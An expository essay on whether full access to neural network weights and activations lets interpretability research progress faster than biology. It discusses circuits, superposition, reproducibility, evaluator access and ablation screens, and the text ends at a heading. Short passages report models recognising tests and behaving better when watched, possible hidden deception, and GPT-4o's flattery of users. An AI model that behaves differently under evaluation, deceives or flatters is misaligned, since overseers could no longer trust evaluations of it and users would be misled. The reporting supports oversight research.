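# Perfect observability of neural networks as a reason to expect faster progress than in biology

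## The argument and its premises

A neural network is a large mathematical function that gets its behaviour from training rather than from a programmer's instructions. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

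Critics doubt that anyone can explain something as large and complicated as a neural network part by part. Researchers in the field often reply that biologists have learned a great deal about cells, bodies and brains, which are also complicated and which nobody designed, and that neural networks are far easier to experiment on. The argument depends on perfect observability, which means that anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight exactly, along with every intermediate value it computes on any input.

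### A circuit small enough to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. The values computed along the way, called activations, change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Most of the computation happens in neurons and attention heads. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one token, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back. An attention head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies over a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance.

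Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced one computation completely in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their model completes Python code, and the task is to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text, where that signal makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark.

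"This text opened with a double quote" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. The connected parts that do the job together form a circuit, in this case one of 12 nodes and 9 connections. To check circuits of this kind, the researchers froze everything outside them at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit and left the rest of the model alone, performance fell apart. (Removing a component's contribution in this way is called ablation.)

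The example is easy to explain because its makers forced the great majority of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron has few connections. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work. Circuits from an ordinary model of similar predictive ability were roughly 16 times as large. The ordinary model is just as open to inspection as the sparse one, so lack of access is not what makes it harder to explain.

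### The objection from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability starts from a mistake. They say large AI models are complex systems, in which countless weak, nonlinear connections join huge numbers of components and the whole has properties that no small group of parts has. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also begin with higher-level patterns. They describe the belief that a model reasons by steps a human could grasp as just "an assumption". They add that a terabyte of weights is hard to summarise in a paragraph, and that any explanation short enough to be useful would leave out the unusual cases where much of the risk lies.

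A separate version of the objection concerns prediction. According to *The limited upside of interpretability*, an advanced AI's behaviour in the world may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to find out what the AI will do is to run it there.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to biology, pointing out that nobody could understand an organism by working up from subatomic particles. That seems right, but biologists did not try to. They found cells, genes and proteins, and could use these to explain organisms. Biology therefore shows that complexity alone need not prevent explanation. It does not settle whether neurons and circuits are useful units for explaining a network, as cells are for an organism, or are too low-level, as subatomic particles are.

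### The reply from better access

In March 2021, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most detailed list of advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021). According to Olah, a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and later record more from the same neurons, which will not have changed. Researchers also know the strength of every connection in an artificial network. A connectome, a complete map of the connections between a nervous system's neurons, does not show how strong those connections are, or which of them excite and which inhibit. In an artificial network, researchers can switch off any neuron or rewrite part of a circuit. They can also adjust an image of random noise until it strongly excites a chosen neuron, which helps to separate what the neuron detects from what merely tends to appear alongside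 it.

Two more advantages on the list have less to do with measurement. First, different laboratories can study the same network, so findings about single neurons accumulate. Olah's collaborators all knew one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in an animal soon loses access to it. Second, image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. InceptionV1 has about 1,000 for early vision, while the corresponding first visual area of the human brain has some 150 million neurons. This second advantage does not carry over well to language models, because even a modest one has hundreds of thousands of distinct neurons.

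Olah was offering advice more than a forecast. Olah wrote that if the field is to move quickly where neuroscience has only made a start after decades, it should exploit these advantages as ruthlessly as it can. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They respond to the worry that training gives networks no incentive to be understandable to humans. Natural selection gave organisms no such incentive either, but limits on energy, space and materials produced recurring designs that biologists could work out. They suggest that limits on the number of weights and on the operations available to a network may have a similar effect. They call the study of networks "unusually amenable to the scientific method", because experiments are fast and cheap and networks are fully observable. Even so, they expect that interpreting networks fully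 will take about as much effort as interpreting biological systems has. The comparison with biology is usually used to support a more optimistic estimate. If theirs is right, any gain in speed has to come from doing the same amount of work faster.

In a brief statement of the argument, Christopher Potts of Stanford University writes that neural networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems because they are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves" (*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, August 2025). He adds that biologists seem undaunted. "Designed" needs qualifying, because people design the architecture and the training, but the circuits emerge from the training. "Closed" is a fair description of a network computing an answer, but it poorly describes an AI agent working on the open internet, which is the case that worries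 people who raise irreducibility.

Eric Ho had made much the same case a month earlier in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, claiming "perfect access" to AI systems and an unlimited ability to experiment on them. He infers that interpretability should be more tractable than biology, provided researchers have enough computing power. Goodfire sells interpretability. It offers partners a platform called Goodfire Silico, and in February 2026 it announced $150 million of new investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. This commercial interest is a reason to discount Ho's confidence somewhat, but less of a reason to discount his argument, since Potts, an academic, makes it in nearly the same terms (although for a meeting that Goodfire co-organised).

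Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, put more weight on controlled experiments in a September 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers routinely run a network twice under identical conditions with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a human brain. But Nanda also pointed out that neuroscience has had decades and a large workforce, while interpretability had only recently grown to a couple of hundred people.

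In March 2026 Olah presented the comparison to neuroscientists in a keynote by video link to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. Olah asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so what is known of it comes from an attendee's notes, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to the notes, Olah said that language models are easier to study than the brain, and that if people cannot figure out the models they probably cannot figure out the brain either. The attendee, also a neuroscientist, agreed, because a researcher can freeze and reset a model and run far more tests on it than on a mouse. The talk was still poorly received. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and the attendee complained that Olah had misjudged an audience that mostly wants to understand animals and brains. Olah's second remark is also weaker than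 it may sound, because it would be just as true if people never understood either.

### What the argument needs

Set out in full, the reply has three premises.

1. Access to neural networks is nearly complete. Researchers can read, repeat and alter almost everything that happens inside them.
2. Lack of access is a main reason why biology has been slow.
3. Networks are not harder than organisms in other ways that cancel the gain.

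If all three premises hold, people should come to understand networks faster than they have come to understand organisms. Most of the statements above defend the first premise, which is also the most secure. It holds best for whoever owns the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders have no idea whether new techniques apply to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures. The access is also only to numbers, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers can see all of them but "just don't know what any of it means".

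The second premise gets much less attention, although it is a claim about the history of another science and could easily be wrong. Poor access has plainly slowed biologists a great deal, but it is less clear that it has been their main obstacle. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) reports that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation, and raises the possibility that neuroscientists need a new concept of understanding. After a tutorial on comparing neural signals, the Cosyne attendee was struck that neuroscientists still debate something as basic as how to compare two sets of them. In these cases, and in a 2017 study that tried neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor, the difficulty was knowing what to look for and what would count as an answer. If such difficulties have been the main obstacle in biology, researchers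 who study neural networks will face them too, however good their measurements.

The most discussed difficulty for the third premise is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models must do something like this. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, probably recognises more people by name than it has neurons (roughly five million), so it cannot give each person a neuron. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, and its exact value will not reveal which of them is present. Nanda describes another difficulty. A model asked which sport Michael Jordan plays probably looks up the fact, but it may at the same time be relying on the word "Jordan" and on how common basketball is as an answer.

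These difficulties weaken the premise less than they might seem to, because brains have versions of them too. The Cosyne attendee remarks, for example, that features spread over many neurons make artificial and biological networks equally painful to understand. Shared difficulties don't affect the comparison, so only those that artificial networks have beyond those of brains count against the premise. The most likely candidates are the size of the largest models and a possible lack of modularity, the division into fairly separate parts that evolution gave organisms.

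Superposition may also be a smaller problem than the field has believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that the classic evidence for it was misread, and that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. If he is right, the third premise is much easier to defend. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the understood share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01 percent. Cammarata and Hilton may disagree less than it appears from their figures,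 since one could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together.

### Faster than biology, or soon enough

The three premises, if true, imply the comparative claim that researchers will understand neural networks faster than they have understood biological systems. Much of the interest in the argument comes from a different claim, the sufficiency claim, which is that researchers will understand frontier models (the most capable models of their time) well enough and soon enough to matter for safety.

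Suppose biology needed *T* years to reach some level of understanding, and work on networks goes *k* times as fast. The comparative claim requires only that *k* is greater than 1, while the sufficiency claim requires *T*/*k* to be less than the time available. If *T* is 100 and *k* is 10 (both figures are invented), the work takes ten years. Olah told the Cosyne audience that they had two to three years to make a difference to the impact of AI. With *T* still at 100, *k* would have to be somewhere between 33 and 50 to meet that schedule. We can't do this calculation for complete understanding, because biology hasn't reached it and *T* is therefore unknown.

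Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly dispute that perfect access is enough for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. They advise planning on the assumption that it will not, and showing that networks are easier to study than mice would not answer them. Ho seems to recognise that easier access does not ensure success. In the same essay that claims perfect access, Ho endorses the description of the field as in a race with the growth of model intelligence and concedes that "success is not guaranteed". Potts holds that networks should be easier to understand than organisms, and also that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without, as far as the public knows, finding a circuit responsible for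 it.

Nanda holds the comparative claim but has given up the strong form of the other claim. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that full understanding of a model "hasn't really panned out" and that there is no realistic prospect of understanding enough to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, because the deception could be in whatever remains unexplained. But "well enough" can also have a more modest meaning, since a tool can be useful even when most of the network is not understood. Nanda has come to favour one such tool, the probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's activations and can flag, for example, that a request is harmful. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Nanda's team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more practical problems like this.

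## Recording, repeating and copying a network's computation

The easiest way to check the claim of nearly complete access is to follow one text through a language model. For example, the text could be "The capital of France is" and the model Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta has published. This model represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, called the residual stream. Everything that one of the model's 126 layers contributes to later layers travels in this stream.

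Within a layer, the attention heads run first, and a researcher can save the relevance weight that each head gives to every earlier token, along with the information it copies. The layer's 53,248 neurons run next, and a researcher can save all their values. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A researcher can read all of these probabilities, including those of tokens the model never produces. The full computation from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

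Recording only copies numbers that the computer has already calculated, so it does not disturb the computation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models by recording at three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the combined output of the neurons, and the residual stream after both. Biologists can't do this for any animal. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) points out that this is far more access than biologists have even to *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons.

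### Reading everything and keeping some of it

Storing the recordings is harder than making them. The space needed to store one token's residual stream after every layer is the number of layers times the length of the stream times the bytes per number. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 12 × 768 × 2 = 18,432 bytes, so a million tokens take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

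*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a 405B model with 126 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, recording them takes about 4.1 megabytes per token (126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes). Recording a billion tokens, a small fraction of the text that such a model learns from, would take about 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes).

The residual stream also takes relatively little storage. The values of all the neurons take another 13 megabytes per token. Storage for the attention heads grows with the square of the text's length, because each head gives each token a relevance weight for every token before it. With 128 heads in each of the model's 126 layers, the relevance weights for one document of 8,000 tokens would fill about a terabyte.

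Google's researchers have met this problem in practice when training sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. The training uses activations recorded over billions of tokens. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), storing the activations for 8 billion tokens, at 4 bytes a number, took about 110 terabytes for one place in one layer of a model with 9 billion weights. All the places and layers of that model and a smaller one took about 19 petabytes. Google DeepMind's announcement of the next version, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts the data stored at about 110 petabytes. The largest model that version covers has 27 billion weights, a fifteenth as many as the largest Llama 3.1.

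The alternative to storing recordings is to discard them and compute them again when needed. *Gemma Scope* calculates that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, so a laboratory with enough disks would usually save money by keeping those it expects to reuse. *Llama Scope* (2024), written with academic budgets in mind, uses software that generates activations, trains autoencoders on them and discards them. This lets a single graphics processor (GPU) handle a model with 8 billion weights, but training several autoencoders on the same layer requires computing the same activations several times.

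At scale, researchers can read any activation in a network but cannot store them all. They can instead save the weights and the input text, which together determine every activation and take up far less space. A researcher who didn't save a neuron's value last year can recompute it by running the network on the same text, as long as the network does the same thing the second time.

### What exact repetition gives

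A network run twice on the same machine, with the same software and the same input, normally computes exactly the same values, down to the last bit. This removes measurement noise. An animal's neurons respond a little differently each time it sees the same picture, so neuroscientists repeat the trial and take an average. Repeating a trial on a network adds no information, and any difference between two runs, however small, is real.

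Exact repetition also allows the matched comparisons that Nanda described. A researcher can run a model on a sentence about Michael Jordan, change only the name, and run it again. Every difference between the two sets of activations then comes from the change of name. Activation patching, which copies a value from one run into the other, relies on this. Such a comparison fails with animals, because seeing the first sentence, picture or maze changes the animal slightly. Even with a model, a matched comparison leaves many values to search through. Changing one name alters thousands of them, and all of these differences are real effects of the change, but some have nothing to do with the model's answer.

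Lindsay points out that when neuroscientists cannot explain a result, they can often blame something they did not measure, such as input from another brain region or a change in the animal's state. People who study artificial networks cannot do this. If they have every value and still lack an explanation, the problem is their methods of analysis. Lindsay concludes that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck" in neuroscience. This weakens the argument's second premise, that poor access is a main reason for biology's slowness, but does not refute it, because poor access could still be the main bottleneck.

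### Copies and checkpoints

A trained network is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it perfectly. One laboratory can damage a copy to see what breaks and still have the original, while another laboratory works on its own copy. Copying also lets researchers in different places study the same neuron, such as the car detector that Olah describes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, 4c:447 (neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1). Olah writes of thousands of such "footholds", neurons that researchers understand fairly well and can use as starting points for exploring the rest. When a colleague at another institution posted a picture made with some of these neurons, Olah could recognise them by eye.

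Biologists come closest to copying a brain by cloning animals, or by inbreeding mice until the members of a strain have almost the same genes. But each animal still grows its own brain from those genes, and Olah notes that even within one laboratory species, every brain has different neurons. Experience adds further differences. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) remarks that genetically identical human twins can have very different lives. A copied neural network has the same connections as the original, including everything that training put into them. The nearest equivalent of an inbred strain would be several networks that engineers train with the same recipe but start from different random numbers. Those networks differ from one another, so a map of one would not be accurate for the others.

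Copying also lets researchers study earlier stages of a network. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved set, called a checkpoint, is a complete working network. Years later, researchers can run the whole series on new inputs to see when an ability or a circuit first appeared. By contrast, an embryologist usually has to kill an embryo to see it in full detail, and must then use a different embryo for the next stage. Researchers can also restart training from a checkpoint with something changed, such as the data, and compare the two outcomes. Lindsay calls experiments like this "'developmental' interventions".

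Much can happen between two checkpoints, however. One checkpoint of the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so nobody saves one after every training step. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's internal state can change abruptly and unpredictably just from training on more text of a similar kind. To see such a change in detail, researchers would have to train again from the last checkpoint before it, with the original data in the original order. Developers who publish their final weights often withhold both the data and the earlier checkpoints, which is one reason Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights are only "sometimes" sufficient for mechanistic interpretability.

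### Why identical prompts can give different answers

A chatbot asked the same question twice will probably give two different answers. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Users of many models can turn off this randomness by setting a number called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. Even then, the answers often differ when they should be identical.

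Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A computer that kept three digits would add 1230 and 23.4 and get 1250. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. He added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

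Horace He shows that the unpredictable timing of a GPU's cores is mostly not the reason the order of additions changes from one run of a language model to the next. Many engineers have assumed that the cores finish at unpredictable times and that the chip adds up their results as they arrive. But multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same answer to the last bit, and a forward pass does not normally use the few operations that behave unpredictably.

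The main cause of the variation is the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The fastest way to divide a sum among the cores depends on the size of the batch, so the software changes the order of additions when that size changes. This affects only the rounding, and no text from other users enters the answer. Users can't control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

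He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. With the temperature at zero, he generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

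The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On a smaller model, a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement. Little effort had gone into making it fast, so these figures are more useful for explaining why companies don't do this by default than for estimating the smallest possible slowdown.

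Hardware also causes differences between runs. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with random sampling turned off in 12 set-ups, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. At the usual 16-bit precision, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits removed the variation on that test entirely and left very little on the others.

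Such tiny errors can matter because the two leading tokens are sometimes almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one set-up, while in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. Once a single token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the two outputs grow further apart over a long chain of reasoning.

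He's fix works for a given machine and set of software, but is not guaranteed to produce the same values on another kind of GPU. A year later, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) still found differences between GPU types, and proposed making the order of every sum depend only on the shape of the calculation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an option that takes less computation, in which the server checks its work and redoes it only for users who need exact results. It also reports that engineers have extended He's approach to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. They can now repeat such training exactly, which would let researchers recover the network's states between saved checkpoints. The paper calls exact reproducibility "a *tractable engineering problem*", and the evidence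 supports that description, whereas no amount of engineering would remove the noise in a brain.

These failures matter less for interpretability than 80 different answers might suggest. Rounding errors become large when they change a token and the model continues writing from it. They stay tiny when a researcher studies activations on a fixed text, because the researcher supplies every token. *Gemma Scope*, for instance, reports that its autoencoders worked about equally well at 16-bit and 32-bit precision. A researcher who wants to study text that a model wrote on a busy server can save it and run it through a copy elsewhere. The exception is a question about a near tie, such as why 8 of the 1,000 answers said "New York City". Presumably the two continuations were almost equally likely and rounding changed which one scored higher, so no circuit would explain the difference.

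### Variation from prompt to prompt

Researchers can repeat a network's computation perfectly on one prompt and still not know what the network will do on another. Michaelov and colleagues cite many studies in which small differences in wording had large effects on language models. A circuit that explains a model's answer to a question may therefore play little part in its answer when someone rewords the question.

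Each prompt gives an exact result, but the variation between prompts forces researchers back to sampling and statistics. They have to choose a set of prompts, measure the activations on all of them and hope that the set represents the cases they care about. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ different texts of only ten tokens, though most are gibberish. Biologists have a similar problem, because they cannot test an animal in every situation. But each test on a network is free of noise and takes so little compute that a researcher can run millions. Even millions of tests may miss the prompts that trigger rare and dangerous behaviour.

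### Who can read the weights

All of this requires the model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can do it with the open models in the examples above. Many of the most capable models are closed, however, so only their developers have the weights, and other researchers need the developers' permission.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an outsider can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some activations or token probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. Perfect observability requires white-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing*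 (2026) reports that most outside evaluations in January 2026 had only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues also note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers with only black-box access to a model lose nearly every advantage described in this section. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that mechanistic interpretability is impossible on a closed model. Even experiments on behaviour are unreliable, because the developer may add hidden instructions or filters whose effects an outsider cannot distinguish from the model's own behaviour. Researchers also cannot be sure they are studying the same model, since developers change models without changing their names. Performance at recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and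 GPT-4. OpenAI has since retired both of those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. Replication is easier with laboratory mice, because other laboratories can order mice of the same strain.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gives examples of what outsiders miss. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Sometimes a model states this suspicion in its reasoning, where an evaluator with black-box access may be able to see it. Anthropic found signs of the suspicion in the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5 percent of cases, but the model had put it into words in only 0.8 percent. Anthropic could do this analysis because it owns the model. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as a company's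 own staff. Apollo would clearly benefit from this, but the gap between the two percentages is a good argument for it.

Charnock and colleagues list several reasons for developers to refuse access to their models' internals, including theft of the weights, leaks of trade secrets and the staff time needed to supervise visitors. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could manage most of these risks, for instance by letting evaluators run certain analyses through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, assumes that developers will not open their models' internals unless the weights are protected, and proposes special hardware that would release the results of an analysis but never the raw weights.

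The law does not settle what access external evaluators should get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision on "adequate access" for evaluators, with activations and gradients as examples. A summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applies those examples to independent external evaluators, whereas Apollo cites them as a provision for in-house evaluators. Charnock and colleagues find that the code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

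AI developers began promising much more access in the autumn of 2026. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, soon listed conditions in response. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, and the research groups METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

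By early December one of the four, Apollo, was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, is quoted in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) saying that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors can check a company's safety procedures without seeing any activations, so the agreement will not necessarily help outsiders observe the models themselves.

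Restricted access only slightly weakens the comparative claim, because researchers can learn how networks work from open models and developers can study their own. It matters more for the sufficiency claim, which is about frontier models in particular. Most of the people who can look inside closed frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and other researchers cannot check their findings.

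## Intervening on any component, and why not everything can be tested

A recording shows which components were active while a model answered a question, but not which ones the answer depended on. A neuron may respond to every mention of basketball and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether it has an effect, researchers change the neuron's value and see whether the answer changes. They can change any number in the network, at any point in the computation, and nothing else changes except as a result.

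### Ablation, patching and weight editing

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model on a text and replaces the component's output with zeros during the forward pass, so the later layers compute from the altered values. The researcher then compares the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, with those from an ordinary run. If the correct token's logit falls, the component was helping to produce that token. Instead of zeros, researchers often use the component's average output over many texts (mean ablation) or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation).

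Nanda explained activation patching to 80,000 Hours with questions about two athletes. A researcher asks the model what sport Michael Jordan plays and saves the activations, then asks what sport Babe Ruth plays, and the model answers baseball. On a third run, again about Ruth, the software overwrites only one component's activation with the value saved from the Jordan run. If the answer changes to basketball, that component carries information that distinguishes the two men. Repeating the third run for every component shows where the model stores this information. However, the method only finds differences between the two prompts. Both questions are in English and about sport, so components that represent only those facts have the same values in both runs, and swapping them changes nothing.

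To do this with a person, a neuroscientist would have to record every neuron in some region while the person considered the question about Jordan, then ask about Ruth and force each of those neurons to repeat its recorded activity. Even with the equipment to do that, nobody can reset a brain between the two questions.

Ablation and patching last for one run, whereas weight editing changes the model permanently. Nanda's example is ROME, a method from David Bau's research group. The researchers looked for a weight change that would make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, saved the altered model and asked it related questions. Asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit had changed more than one sentence. But the researchers could still be wrong about what the edit had done, even though they knew exactly which weights they had changed. Later work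 found that merely mentioning the tower could make an edited model answer "Rome" to unrelated questions, such as where Barack Obama was born. Nanda's explanation is that the method had added a new fact strong enough to drown out the old one, rather than replacing it.

### Counting the experiments

Researchers can easily ablate every attention head in a small model one at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so this takes 144 runs per prompt. But the effect of removing one head often depends on which others are present. To find out how, researchers have to remove heads in combination, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of heads.

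| Parts | Number | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Neurons in GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 679 million | 8.3 trillion | 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ |
| Heads in Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 130 million | 700 billion | 10⁴⁸⁵⁵ |
| Genes in baker's yeast | about 6,000 | 18 million | 36 billion | 10¹⁸⁰⁶ |

If a computer ran 100 such experiments on GPT-2 small every second (an invented but plausible figure), it would test all pairs of heads in under two minutes and all triples in about 80 minutes. All pairs of neurons would take 79 days, and all triples about 2,600 years. Testing every subset of the heads would take some 10²³ times the age of the universe. Faster computers would make it feasible to test all neuron triples, but no conceivable computer could test all subsets of the heads.

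These figures also cover only one prompt and one kind of ablation. A thousand prompts would take a thousand times as long, and a component can be set to many values besides zero. Gradients give a quick estimate of the effect of changing each component slightly, but they too describe the network with all other components intact.

### What biologists learned by deleting genes

Biologists have already carried out exhaustive screens of this kind on baker's yeast. They first built a collection of strains that each lack one gene. According to Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *TheCellMap.org*, only about 20 percent of the roughly 6,000 genes are necessary for survival under standard laboratory conditions. They think it more likely that evolution has given the cell extensive protection against the loss of any one gene than that the cell hardly needs the other four-fifths.

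To study that protection, biologists use robots to cross the strains and produce double mutants, which lack two genes. They measure the size of each double mutant's colony and compare it with the size expected if the two deletions acted independently. If one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 of normal and the other to 0.8, the expected growth with both is 0.72. A much smaller colony indicates a negative interaction. In the extreme case, the cell survives either deletion alone but not both together. A larger colony indicates a positive interaction, which can happen when both genes help to build the same molecular machine, because once one deletion has broken the machine, the other does no further harm.

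*Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes an early screen that tested 132 genes against about 4,700 deletion strains. In 2016 Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues published a nearly complete map of interactions between yeast genes in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They made about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. A cell cannot survive without its essential genes, so for these they used mutant versions that work only partly at a chosen temperature. About 4 percent of the double mutants grew differently than expected from the single mutants, with about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones.

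The map of 900,000 interactions also helped show what genes do. Each gene has a profile, the set of genes it interacts with, and genes with similar profiles tend to do related work. When Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes by profile similarity alone, the smallest groups matched protein complexes and pathways. These combined into larger groups that matched biological processes such as DNA repair, and the largest groups matched compartments of the cell. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as the others. The team also used the map positions of several poorly understood genes to predict what those genes do, and confirmed the predictions by experiment.

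The yeast map is encouraging for people who study networks, because testing pairs was enough to reveal much of the cell's organisation. Testing all triples would have taken over 1,500 times as many mutants. An equivalent map of the heads in GPT-2 small is a far smaller job and needs no robots. But colony size reflects nearly everything a cell must do to grow, whereas an ablation usually measures the effect on one kind of prompt, so researchers would need a separate map for each task. Biologists also already knew that genes were sensible units to delete, and it is still unclear whether heads and neurons are.

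### Components that cover for one another

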